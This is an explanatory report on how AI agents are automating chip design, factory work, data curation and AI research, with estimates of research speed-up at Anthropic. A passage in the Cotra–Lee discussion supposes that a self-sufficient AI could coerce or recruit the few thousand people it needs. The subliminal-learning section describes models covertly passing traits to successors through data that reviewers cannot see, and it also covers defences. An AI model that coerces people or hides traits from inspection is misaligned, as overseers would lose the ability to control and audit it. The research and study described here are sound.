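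Two people at Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, wrote the specification for an AI chip called Redwood. The company's AI agents then designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. Redwood runs AI models on an FPGA, and the company says it outperforms Nvidia's Jetson, a computer for robots and similar devices. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". That description is fair because an FPGA cannot show how fast a manufactured version would be or how much power it would use.

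The same company left more of the architecture of its Frostbite processor to the agents. According to Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026), the agents read research papers, built rough models of several ideas and settled on interaction nets. In this approach, a program is a network of nodes that runs by rewriting connected pairs. The pairs never overlap, so the chip can rewrite many at once, whereas an ordinary processor needs extra circuits to work out which instructions depend on each other. The company deleted the agents' first plan, which ran to 141 pages, because many of its estimates were badly wrong.

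People chose 25 test programs and let the agents tune the design on ten of them. Across all 25, Frostbite did an average of 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional core. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that the ratio was 6.02 on the ten tuning programs and 3.83 on the other 15. The lower figure is the better guide to new programs. The conventional core was a modest design that Architect Labs does not name, all the power figures come from models, and existing software will not run on Frostbite. Even so, the agents made architectural choices that Verkor's first system had left to people.

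Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to use AI to design better chips, which would in turn run better AI. It has raised $335 million, according to its entry at DAC, a chip-design conference. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a language model that cost $32 million to develop. The company says a private variant powers its chip-design platform, but the announcement reports the model's scores only for coding, not for chip design.

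### What a faulty chip costs

If a training script has a bug, an engineer can usually fix it and restart from the last saved state, losing a few hours of computing. A bug in a chip design is built into every copy of the chip. Firmware can work around some faults, and a small wiring change may need only a few new masks, the patterned plates the factory uses to print each layer. A serious fault needs a full set of masks, which Krishna and colleagues estimate costs more than $30 million for a 2-nanometre chip. The company also has to wait months for the new chips, and Wong and colleagues say even a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars.

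These costs justify extensive checking. Suppose a final review reduces the chance of needing a second full set of masks by 10 percentage points. At $30 million a set, the review saves an average of $3 million on masks. If the delay would have cost $1 billion, it saves another $100 million on average. For a script whose failure wastes $10,000 of computing, the same reduction in risk saves only $1,000. The savings from checking a full-size training run are closer to those for a chip.

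Chip companies therefore have good reason to keep people at sign-off even when agents do most of the design. Verkor calls human review the major bottleneck in its work, and the only remedy it has found is for designers to think through the main constraints beforehand. Siemens (2026) says customers need agents whose work is continuously checked by deterministic tools, which always give the same answer for the same design. Siemens sells such tools, but its point is sound, because an agent that is right 99% of the time becomes much more useful if something else reliably catches the other 1%.

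The check also has to be independent of the agent. Verkor's processor used an existing instruction set, so the agents could compare it with a simulator that other people had written and tested. Frostbite's instruction set was new and had no established simulator. If an agent misunderstands what a chip should do and writes both the circuit and the tests, the circuit may still pass. A human reviewer can add the most by checking whether the specification and tests match what users will need.

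Faster design speeds up the whole process by a smaller factor, because chips still have to be fabricated. Verkor predicts that teams using agents will reach tape-out in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. At the midpoints of those ranges, design time would fall from 27 months to 4.5, a sixfold speedup. Suppose fabrication then takes three months, debugging another three and a second fabrication run three more. The whole project would fall from 36 months to 13.5, a speedup of about 2.7 times. Even if design took no time, nine months would remain. Agents could shorten those too if better verification made the second run unnecessary.

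Cheaper design would probably lead to more kinds of chip, because a large saving would let companies order chips for narrower purposes. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the cost of designing a 3-nanometre chip at $600–650 million and says labour makes up roughly 50–70% of design costs. Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, so it has an interest in that figure. Even with cheaper design, companies would still compete for space in the same few factories.

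### Tacit knowledge in the factory

TSMC, a company in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Its factories already move wafers between machines automatically. People maintain the machines, trace defects to their causes and adjust the settings, and much of what they know has never been written down.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, discusses with Cotra what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people know things like which setting prevents which problem on one particular machine.

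Training an AI system on all of a chip designer's files would not teach it how a factory makes chips. The factory gives its customers a design kit with the electrical behaviour of its components and the rules that a layout has to follow. Wong and colleagues note that even the largest customers never see the temperatures, chemicals or other details of the process.

Reed thinks AI developers would struggle to collect this knowledge even with full cooperation. In an example he gave Transformer, every TSMC employee wears a camera, describes their work aloud and answers an AI system's questions. He expects that developers would need months of recordings just to begin, that their first attempt at training would fail, and that they would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Reed argues that delays like these would add several years to an intelligence explosion that others expect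 to take less than a year.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has a good answer to the tacit-knowledge argument. Companies already have a financial reason to train AI on valuable factory work, so by the time AI can run its own research, it may have learned much of this work too. Reed's months of recording would then cause no delay. Cotra also expects future systems to learn more like a capable new employee, by reading the manuals, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error.

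Both replies depend on the factories. TSMC protects its methods carefully and might not want to teach them to an AI developer, though it could train a system of its own. Trial and error is also slow, because a wafer spends months in production and a mistake in an early step may not show up until someone tests the finished chip. Measurements during production give earlier warning, and engineers already use software to simulate steps such as etching before they try them on silicon. But a general simulation would not include the quirks of one ageing machine, which are the subject of Lee's example.

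Lee also questions whether automating a factory would be worth much. It would save some wages, but the machines might not run any faster. Cotra replies that the benefit would come from building more factories, since AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable but suspects that the shortage is of expertise rather than manual labour. If so, an AI adviser that knew the machines well could help less experienced technicians long before robots could replace them.

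### Equipment, electricity and repairs

Chipmakers would still have to wait for equipment even if they had more workers, human or artificial. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest layers of advanced chips. Each costs well over $100 million, and customers usually order more than a year ahead. A new factory takes several years to build and bring up to full production. AI could help ASML's suppliers plan and design, but they would still have to make precise lenses, mirrors and lasers in larger numbers.

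Companies building data centres also have to wait for electricity. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that a data centre takes two to three years to build, while a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight. Waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. Companies can avoid part of the delay by generating power on site, but gas turbines also have waiting lists. Better software can get more use out of an existing connection, as AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule did for Google's machines, but it cannot replace the connection.

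These limits might loosen a lot if robots did the building. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes a calculation by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar-power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. The calculation assumes the robots already exist. Epoch AI knows of no other public work that starts with a stated level of AI ability and estimates how long a particular physical technology would take. Most predictions in this area therefore rest on analogy.

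Once the machines are running, software handles many of the failures. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. It attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automatic systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and only three required significant intervention by staff. At the same failure rate per chip, a job on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Software can restart the job on working machines, but without technicians to replace broken parts, the supply of working machines would gradually run down.

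### How long would AI need people?

Cotra and Lee disagree most about when AI systems could manage without any of this human work. Cotra calls AI systems self-sufficient if they could keep their power plants and factories running, mine new materials, and go on building chips and robots even if every person died. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

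Cotra and Lee agree that AI might have most of the necessary intelligence within a decade. Cotra thinks software is the main thing holding back today's humanoid robots, so better AI could make existing designs useful, and factories could then double their output every year or so. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also a problem because of their hands, cost and need for repairs. Even a very intelligent robot is of little use if its elbow motor fails after a week. Lee points to a company whose delivery robots already worked well six years ago. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere.

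Lee also expects specialised machines to stay cheaper than humanoid ones for most jobs. A factory might automate 99% of a task with a robot bolted to the floor and pay a person to bring it parts. This would greatly increase output without removing the need for people. If a mine in Chile needs someone for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile, so the small remainders across the economy would together require many workers. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots could take over many of these remainders at once, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

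A milestone short of full self-sufficiency may be more useful. Cotra considers a world where AI runs everything and a small number of people do unskilled physical work, wearing cameras and following instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but that it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough. The number matters for safety because an AI system that needed only a few thousand people might be able to coerce or recruit them.

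Cotra also considers a route without humanoid robots, in which very capable AI could direct laboratory research and develop small machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it might take decades. No current factory resembles this, so neither has much evidence.

Lee's examples give good reason to expect delays, because the machines worked and still spread slowly. They are weaker evidence about a period when AI does much of the engineering and chip shortages make automating factories far more profitable than automating lunch delivery. Reed's argument fits either forecast, since a few extra years would rule out a complete takeover of hardware within months but not within Cotra's decade.

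Lee and Cotra both say they would change their minds if robots improved faster or slower than they expect. Lee would watch how many humanoid robots companies build, what they cost and how easily people can repair them. Cotra would also like someone to count the people still needed across the whole supply chain, from mines and power plants to TSMC. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

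## Do hardware and data engineers lack perceptual abilities?

Technicians and factory engineers rely on their eyes, ears and hands, and data engineers look through samples of text and images. The claim that hardware and data engineers lack certain perceptual abilities has no well-known source. It could mean that AI systems doing this work lack senses that people have, so people would be needed for longer. It could also mean that human engineers cannot perceive what matters in chips and data, so they would have less to contribute. Both interpretations could be partly true.

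### Perception, knowledge and instruments

Perceptual ability is the capacity to notice relevant features of something by sight, touch, hearing or inspection. It is easy to confuse with other advantages people have, such as tacit knowledge and access. Suppose an engineer walking past a vacuum pump in a chip factory hears its sound change and realises that a bearing is about to fail. Hearing the change took perceptual ability. She also had tacit knowledge, because she had learned from experience that this change comes a few days before a breakdown, and she had access, because she was next to the pump.

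An AI system could miss the fault for any of these reasons, and each has a different remedy. A microphone would give it access to the sound, and perhaps better hearing than hers, since worn bearings also give off ultrasound. Recordings of pumps that later failed could teach it which sounds precede a failure. Its perception is the problem only if it has the recordings and still cannot tell the two sounds apart.

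Hardware engineers already perceive much of their work through instruments. The smallest features on an advanced chip are tens of nanometres across or less, far smaller than the shortest wavelength of visible light (about 400 nanometres), so engineers need electron microscopes to see them. An oscilloscope shows a voltage as a curve on a screen, but it also stores the voltage as a list of numbers that software can read. A sense that an AI system lacks therefore holds up automation only if developers cannot train the system to have it, replace it with a sensor or arrange the work so that nobody needs it.

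### How well models read ordinary pictures

The best comparisons with people come from general vision tests. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 522 questions about photographs and videos that any attentive adult should be able to answer, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People answered 93.1% correctly. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly with the pictures and 6.6% without them.

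The researchers also sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, such as missing a decisive detail or misjudging a size or direction, 41% to a failure to infer something the picture did not show, and only 5% to faulty logic. When a question asked what someone could physically do with an object, 62% of the errors came from misjudging size and fit. A technician makes this kind of judgement before sliding a server into a crowded rack.

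Guo and colleagues kept only questions on which all their reviewers agreed. This probably raised the human score, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 40 points.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026) tested simpler skills, using only questions that three people had independently answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra got 65.6% of the questions right in at least one of three attempts. Counting was much harder, and no model scored above 27.5%. Asked how many rings in a picture were exactly the same colour, GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121, when the correct number was 106.

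Models also reported what an image would likely contain instead of what it showed. One speech bubble contained the misspelled word "cirto", and GPT-6 Astra read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", all three times. An inspector who made this mistake would read the usual part number on a component printed with the wrong one.

These scores exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers removed questions that models found easy. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-6 Astra answered 21 of 25 questions about following a line through a tangle, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released earlier in 2026, answered seven. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, the score rose from 30.0% to 53.6% between the same two models. Counting improved too, but only from 10.7% to 27.5%. Some of the gaps are closing quickly and may not be permanent.

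High scores on expert questions are weak evidence of perception. According to *BabyVision* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures. But in 2024, a model scored 42.9% on the same test without the pictures, because knowledge and clues in the wording can make up for not seeing them. Making models larger does not seem to be enough to solve the problem. *KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models with children aged six and seven on basic visual tasks, and found that larger models did not perform proportionally better.

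### Schematics and chip layouts

Engineers use two main kinds of circuit drawing. A schematic shows which components connect to which, and a layout shows the shapes the factory will make. Models have trouble with both, especially when they have to count or follow wires.

*Circuit-MLLM* (Deng, Jiang et al., 2026) tested models on schematics. GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, identified a component's type correctly 96.5% of the time. It counted all the components correctly in 43.6% of cases and listed all the connections correctly in only 30.2%. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow wires outward from a component. Training raised its share of correct connection lists from 15.2% to 57.3%, but on the hardest diagrams the trained model reached only 28.5%.

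Training worked better on layouts. *THEIA* (Chiari, Viola and colleagues, 2026) used images of analog circuits, which handle continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-5.2, also from late 2025, and from a small open model before and after training on each task.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Small model before training | Small model after training |
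|---|---|---|---|
| Name a single component | 100 | 19 | 100 |
| Name a simple circuit | 83 | 17 | 85 |
| Count components in a simple circuit | 20 | 23 | 93 |
| Count components in a complex layout | 26 | 24 | 89 |
| Find simple circuits within a complex layout | 10 | 20 | 91 |

So a model that thousands of engineers could run on their own machines learned to read these images far better than a much larger general model. But some of its skill was probably specific to those drawings. Another small model that Chiari and colleagues trained counted components correctly in 83% of cases on their own layouts, but in 74% when the layouts came from different software. Neither this study nor the one on schematics tested human engineers, so they don't show how far models are behind.

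Developers can also pair a language model with a specialised network that processes images. *Inspector* (2026) describes a system in which small image-recognition networks examine the layout and a language model handles the conversation. The whole system has about 1 billion parameters and beat much larger general models on layout tasks.

Most design work, though, doesn't require reading the design from an image. Chiari and colleagues used a program to extract the correct component counts for their test from the layout file. Design teams have their own layout files and can do the same. For circuit boards, *PCB-QA* (2026) gave models the design as structured text and asked 480 questions about it. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a fairly small model, answered 93% correctly. Reading a schematic as an image matters mainly when the original file is missing, as with an old manual or a diagram in a research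 paper.

### Drawing a layout without looking at it

*AnalogLayoutWorld* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could produce layouts themselves. An agent had three hours to turn a finished analog circuit into a layout. It wrote code that placed the shapes, then ran programs that checked the spacing, compared the result with the circuit and simulated its electrical behaviour. The 40 tasks included amplifiers, oscillators and voltage regulators.

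GPT-6 Astra's layouts matched the circuit in 98.3% of attempts, passed all the electrical simulations in 82.5%, and met all the benchmark's requirements in 70.8%. Most of the layouts that passed the simulations but were not fully accepted had an unsuitable overall shape. For one oscillator, all three of GPT-6 Astra's layouts were between 22 and 27 times as long as they were wide, when the limit was 4, which would make them very hard to fit beside other circuits.

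A person would notice the strip at a glance, but the agent could have found its proportions without seeing it, by dividing its length by its width. Its difficulty was with a long resistor. When it folded the resistor to save space, the layout no longer matched the circuit, so it went back to a straight one more than 200 micrometres long. In one attempt, it built a more compact arrangement of the transistors and then abandoned it. Better eyesight would not have shown the agent how to save space and still match the circuit. Novara, a specialised system from the same developers, solved the problem with a nearly square layout.

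Automatic checks can also miss what an experienced engineer would look for. In a design for a 30-milliamp voltage regulator, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash connected two metal layers with only ten vias, the small vertical links between layers. The layout passed every simulation, but each via can safely carry only 0.48 milliamps, so the design needed at least 63. The researchers found the weakness using a separate quality measure they had developed with layout engineers. Once someone has thought of such a check, software can apply it to every layout.

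Models are less reliable at judging drawings by eye. *MultModLM* (2026) had two language models assess whether computer-generated schematics were correct. Cohen's kappa, a measure of how much two judges agree beyond chance, was close to zero for both, even though the models also had the code describing each circuit. The study recommends keeping people involved in checking schematics.

### Inspecting boards and wafers

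A finished board or chip may have no file listing its faults, so someone or something has to examine it. In *UniPCB*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested models on inspecting circuit boards, where defects can be subtle and the parts are densely packed. General models did poorly, but a model the researchers trained on examples arranged in stages, much as a human inspector learns, did better.

Wafers are easier in one respect, because the important picture often comes from electrical tests. A wafer map marks which chips passed and which failed, and the pattern can point to a cause. A line of failures may come from a scratch, and a ring from uneven processing near the edge. Ordinary image classifiers have sorted such maps for years. Finding the cause is harder, and *WaferSAGE* (2026) argues that general industrial inspection systems do not locate defects and identify their causes precisely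 enough for semiconductors.

AI models may mainly lack training examples. *SemiFA* (2026) describes agents that write reports on failed chips, using a separate image network to classify the defect. It says the primary bottleneck for this kind of model in industry is a lack of specialised training data. Chipmakers own the best collections of defect images and could train inspection models on them, so the problem is more about access to data than perceptual ability. New kinds of defect are the exception, because there are no earlier images of them. A good engineer may notice that something looks odd without knowing what it is, and none of these tests measures that ability well.

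### Robots

Installing and repairing machines requires both perception and movement. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model and reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, which tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. The tasks are too different to compare the results directly, but it is hard to imagine robots without any useful perception achieving either one.

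A 96% success rate is still low for a long job. If a robot has to plug in 50 cables and each attempt independently succeeds 96% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only about 13% of the time. If it notices every failure and can try once more, its success rate per cable rises to 99.84%, and it connects all 50 about 92% of the time. Perceiving its own mistakes can therefore help a robot more than a modest improvement in its movement.

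Data centres are a good place to get that kind of feedback, because a network port can report whether its cable works, and a camera and force sensors can provide more. A damaged connector that works today but fails next month is harder to detect, since the port will report no problem. A technician might feel that the plug went in badly. A robot with touch sensors could in principle learn to detect this too, but someone would have to collect enough examples of bad connections and their later failures.

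Weak vision also affects data work when the data includes pictures. A model that miscounts objects will write wrong captions, and a successor trained on those captions may learn the mistake. Developers can avoid some of this with synthetic images, because a program that draws 106 rings can record the exact number. Photographs of real scenes still need a reliable automatic counter or a person to count the objects.

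The claim that AI systems lack perceptual abilities applies best to work on physical objects, particularly judging whether things fit, handling unfamiliar parts and finding new kinds of defects. It applies partly to image labelling, and poorly to chip design and work with text and code, where the system can read the underlying file.

### Can people recognise good training data?

Data engineers often read samples of text to judge whether a collection is good enough. *DataComp-LM* (2024) tested how useful these judgements are. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors rated 499 web documents as good or bad for training a language model, with three people rating each document. The instructions gave a noodle recipe as an example of a good document and a notice about a telephone prayer line as a bad one. On average, the raters agreed 71% of the time.

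The researchers had trained a model on the documents selected by each of several automatic filters, so they could check whether the filters that agreed most with people also chose the best training data. They measured agreement as the chance that a filter ranks a document people called good above one they called bad, so guessing gives 50%.

One filter used a language model to judge whether each document was helpful. It scored about 82% for agreement with people, but a model trained on the documents it selected scored only about 28.5% on standard tests. Models trained on documents selected by several simple word-pattern filters scored above 31%, although those filters scored lower for agreement with people, at about 73%. The best and worst of these simple filters agreed with people about equally well, so the human ratings would not have helped in choosing between them.

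Software had already removed duplicates and obvious junk, so the experiment does not show that people fail to recognise spam. The researchers also did not train a model on documents that people had picked. They suggest that human curators may choose collections with too little variety. This is plausible, because a rater judges one document at a time, and a good document adds much less to a collection that already has many like it.

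Other results in *DataComp-LM* also go against intuition. A filter trained on answers to instructions and popular posts from the forum Explain Like I'm Five led to a score of 41.0, while one trained to prefer pages like Wikipedia led to 35.7, even though an encyclopedia seems like a safe model of good text. Adding Wikipedia, books and other respected sources to the researchers' best web data made the model slightly worse.

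Practice can make raters more consistent. For *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), 15 people rated 511 documents for educational value. In a pilot without a training session, some raters misunderstood the task despite having written guidelines, and the researchers concluded that the session was essential. But consistent ratings of educational value help in choosing training data only if educational value is what the next model needs, and raters can't determine that by reading the documents, however carefully.

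Language models may share this weakness, since the filter that agreed most with people was a language model prompted to judge the data. Training small models on the data did distinguish good from bad. AI agents can run many such experiments, and this may matter more for automating data work than whether they have better intuitions than people.

### Subliminal learning

Some properties of training data are invisible to any reader. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass a preference to another model through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed everything but the numbers and trained a "student" model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.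 Language models asked to examine the data could not reliably detect the preference either.

Part of the signal can be simple statistics. Suppose a model normally begins 1% of its lists with a particular number, and the preference for owls raises this to 1.5%. Someone who reads 100 lists will see the number once or twice in either case. A program that counts 10,000 lists will find it about 150 times instead of 100, a difference of about five times the usual variation from chance. The program needs lists from the ordinary model for comparison, because a count of 150 isn't suspicious by itself.

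*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this idea with small models by replacing the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. Students in the Pythia model family still acquired 40–92% of the original effect, but those in the OLMo family acquired only 5–36%, so the order or context of the numbers must also carry information.

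The effect depends heavily on how the student model is trained and prompted. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) mostly used Qwen, a Chinese open model with 7 billion parameters. They found the effect only with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the conversation opened with the same instructions as in training, and in 13% when it had no opening instructions.

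However, Tang and colleagues got a transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small Pythia model, so LoRA is not always necessary. They also found that the teacher and student can be different models, though the effect is then much weaker. When both were copies of the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any untreated student, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and were trained on their data in a different order, only 19% did, typically by less than one point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

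The effect may be near its strongest when a company trains a successor on an earlier model's output and both start from the same network. An unwanted trait could then survive even if reviewers read every example, because people cannot see the signal that carries it. But companies can keep records of which model produced the data, compare the new model's behaviour with a control, or use a different base model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also describes a method, tested on eight kinds of training task, that identifies and blocks the transfer of traits without making the student worse at its task.

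### Circuits that engineers cannot explain

Hardware can also work for reasons people cannot see. In 1996, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to configure an FPGA, a rewirable chip, to distinguish a low tone from a high one. The search eventually succeeded, but the resulting circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled some parts of the chip that had no wired connection to the output. It also got worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip. The circuit apparently relied on physical side effects that engineers normally try to avoid.

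In late 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University, working with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, published a method for designing the metal structures on wireless chips. A neural network quickly predicts how a pattern of metal will affect radio waves, and a search program uses the predictions to find patterns that meet a specification. Human designers usually combine familiar shapes such as coils and straight lines. The program's patterns look almost random, but the chips the group made with them performed well in tests. Sengupta said of the structures, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He also warned that the software sometimes produces faulty designs that people still have to correct.

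Engineers can see every piece of metal in such a pattern and calculate how the pattern behaves, because it obeys the same equations as any other circuit. But they lack a simple explanation of why this pattern works and a similar one doesn't, so an engineer who wants a slightly different frequency can't tell which piece to move and has to run the search again. Engineers can still check the result by measuring whether the manufactured chip meets the specification.

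The claim that human engineers cannot perceive what matters is most accurate for statistical traces in large datasets and for the value of a single document to a future model, where it is true of people working without tools. It is wrong about private information, obvious spam and many labelling errors, which people can recognise by reading. It is also mostly wrong about unusual circuits, because engineers can observe and test a design even when they cannot explain it.

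## How much AI is speeding up AI companies' research

AI systems can do much of the work of building a successor without making it arrive much sooner. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Progress speed-up is how many times faster models improve than they did before AI helped, and it is usually much smaller because research also takes computing time. For example, if researchers spend half of a project waiting for training runs and AI makes them four times as fast at the rest, the labour uplift is 4, but by Amdahl's law the project goes only 1.6 times faster.

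Most published figures are about code and staff opinions on labour uplift, because companies can collect these much more easily than they can measure research progress.

### Counting code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports a similar rise at Google, where AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026. Google's developers reviewed the AI-generated code. The two companies count different things, so the figures don't show which is further ahead.

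The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much work people have stopped doing. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day, nearly all written by hand, and now merges 800. If Claude writes 80% of those, 160 lines still come from other sources, more than the original 100. People probably write fewer than 160, because some of those lines come from other automatic tools and some are Claude's but not attributed to it by Anthropic. But Claude has clearly added a lot of code that nobody would otherwise have written.

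The extra code is probably worth less per line, since engineers tend to do the most valuable work first. For example, if the value of code grew with the square root of its quantity, 8 times as much code would be worth about 2.8 times as much. Anthropic says the 8-times figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

An example from Anthropic shows why the gain from AI is hard to calculate. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic probably would not have paid someone to do that, so the gain should be measured by how much the company benefited from having fewer errors.

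Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds without correction. On the most open-ended coding tasks, the rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. This is better evidence that engineers can delegate difficult work than a line count is, although another copy of Claude judges the sessions and the mix of tasks changes over time.

### What developers believe about their own speed

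In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have considered the question carefully.

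A 2025 trial by METR gives good reason to doubt such estimates. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on projects they already knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

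So a developer in the trial who would have needed 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it and thought it had taken 80. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same proportion, the 4-times speedup they reported would really be about 2.7 times. The two groups did different work with very different models, so this only indicates how large the error could be. The trial's speed result is also out of date, because the trial tested tools from early 2025.

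METR began a follow-up in August 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include the possibility that AI made no difference, but the estimate for returning developers was far from the 19% slowdown in the first trial.

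The follow-up had a serious problem because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. Across all ten, AI saves 20% of the time. If the developer holds back the four that AI helps with, the trial measures no saving. METR concluded that its estimates of the time saved were probably too low and that it had to redesign the experiment.

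People may exaggerate how much AI helps them, while a trial that requires them to work without it underestimates the help because it misses the tasks on which AI helps most. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

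### Measuring progress itself

Another approach is to measure whether AI companies' models are improving faster, without looking at how their researchers work. METR does this with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Anthropic, time horizons have been doubling about every four months, whereas they used to double every seven.

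Anthropic's three examples are too few to show whether growth in the length of tasks its models can do is speeding up or slowing down. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about 90 minutes, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. Task length doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second.

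The newest models are also becoming too capable for existing tests to measure well. METR could establish only that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's November update on later models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

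An index can avoid depending on one set of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, developed by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks by estimating an ability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope α for each benchmark, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability *C* equals a benchmark's difficulty *D* should score 50%. As α(*C* − *D*) rises to 1, 2 and 3, the expected score rises to 73%, 88% and 95%. Each step is the same gain in ability, but the score rises by less each time, so progress would seem to be slowing if measured on that benchmark alone. The index corrects for this by using harder benchmarks to separate the stronger models.

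Anthropic has its own version of the index, called AECI. Its points have no natural unit, so "twice as fast" means that models gain twice as many points per year, not that they become twice as useful.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside estimate so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed them its estimates of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model.

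METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work. It does accept free use of the companies' models, according to Chan and Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in, so Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It is hard to tell which result would have suited the company better, because faster progress appeals to investors but also strengthens the case for regulation.

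METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
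| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

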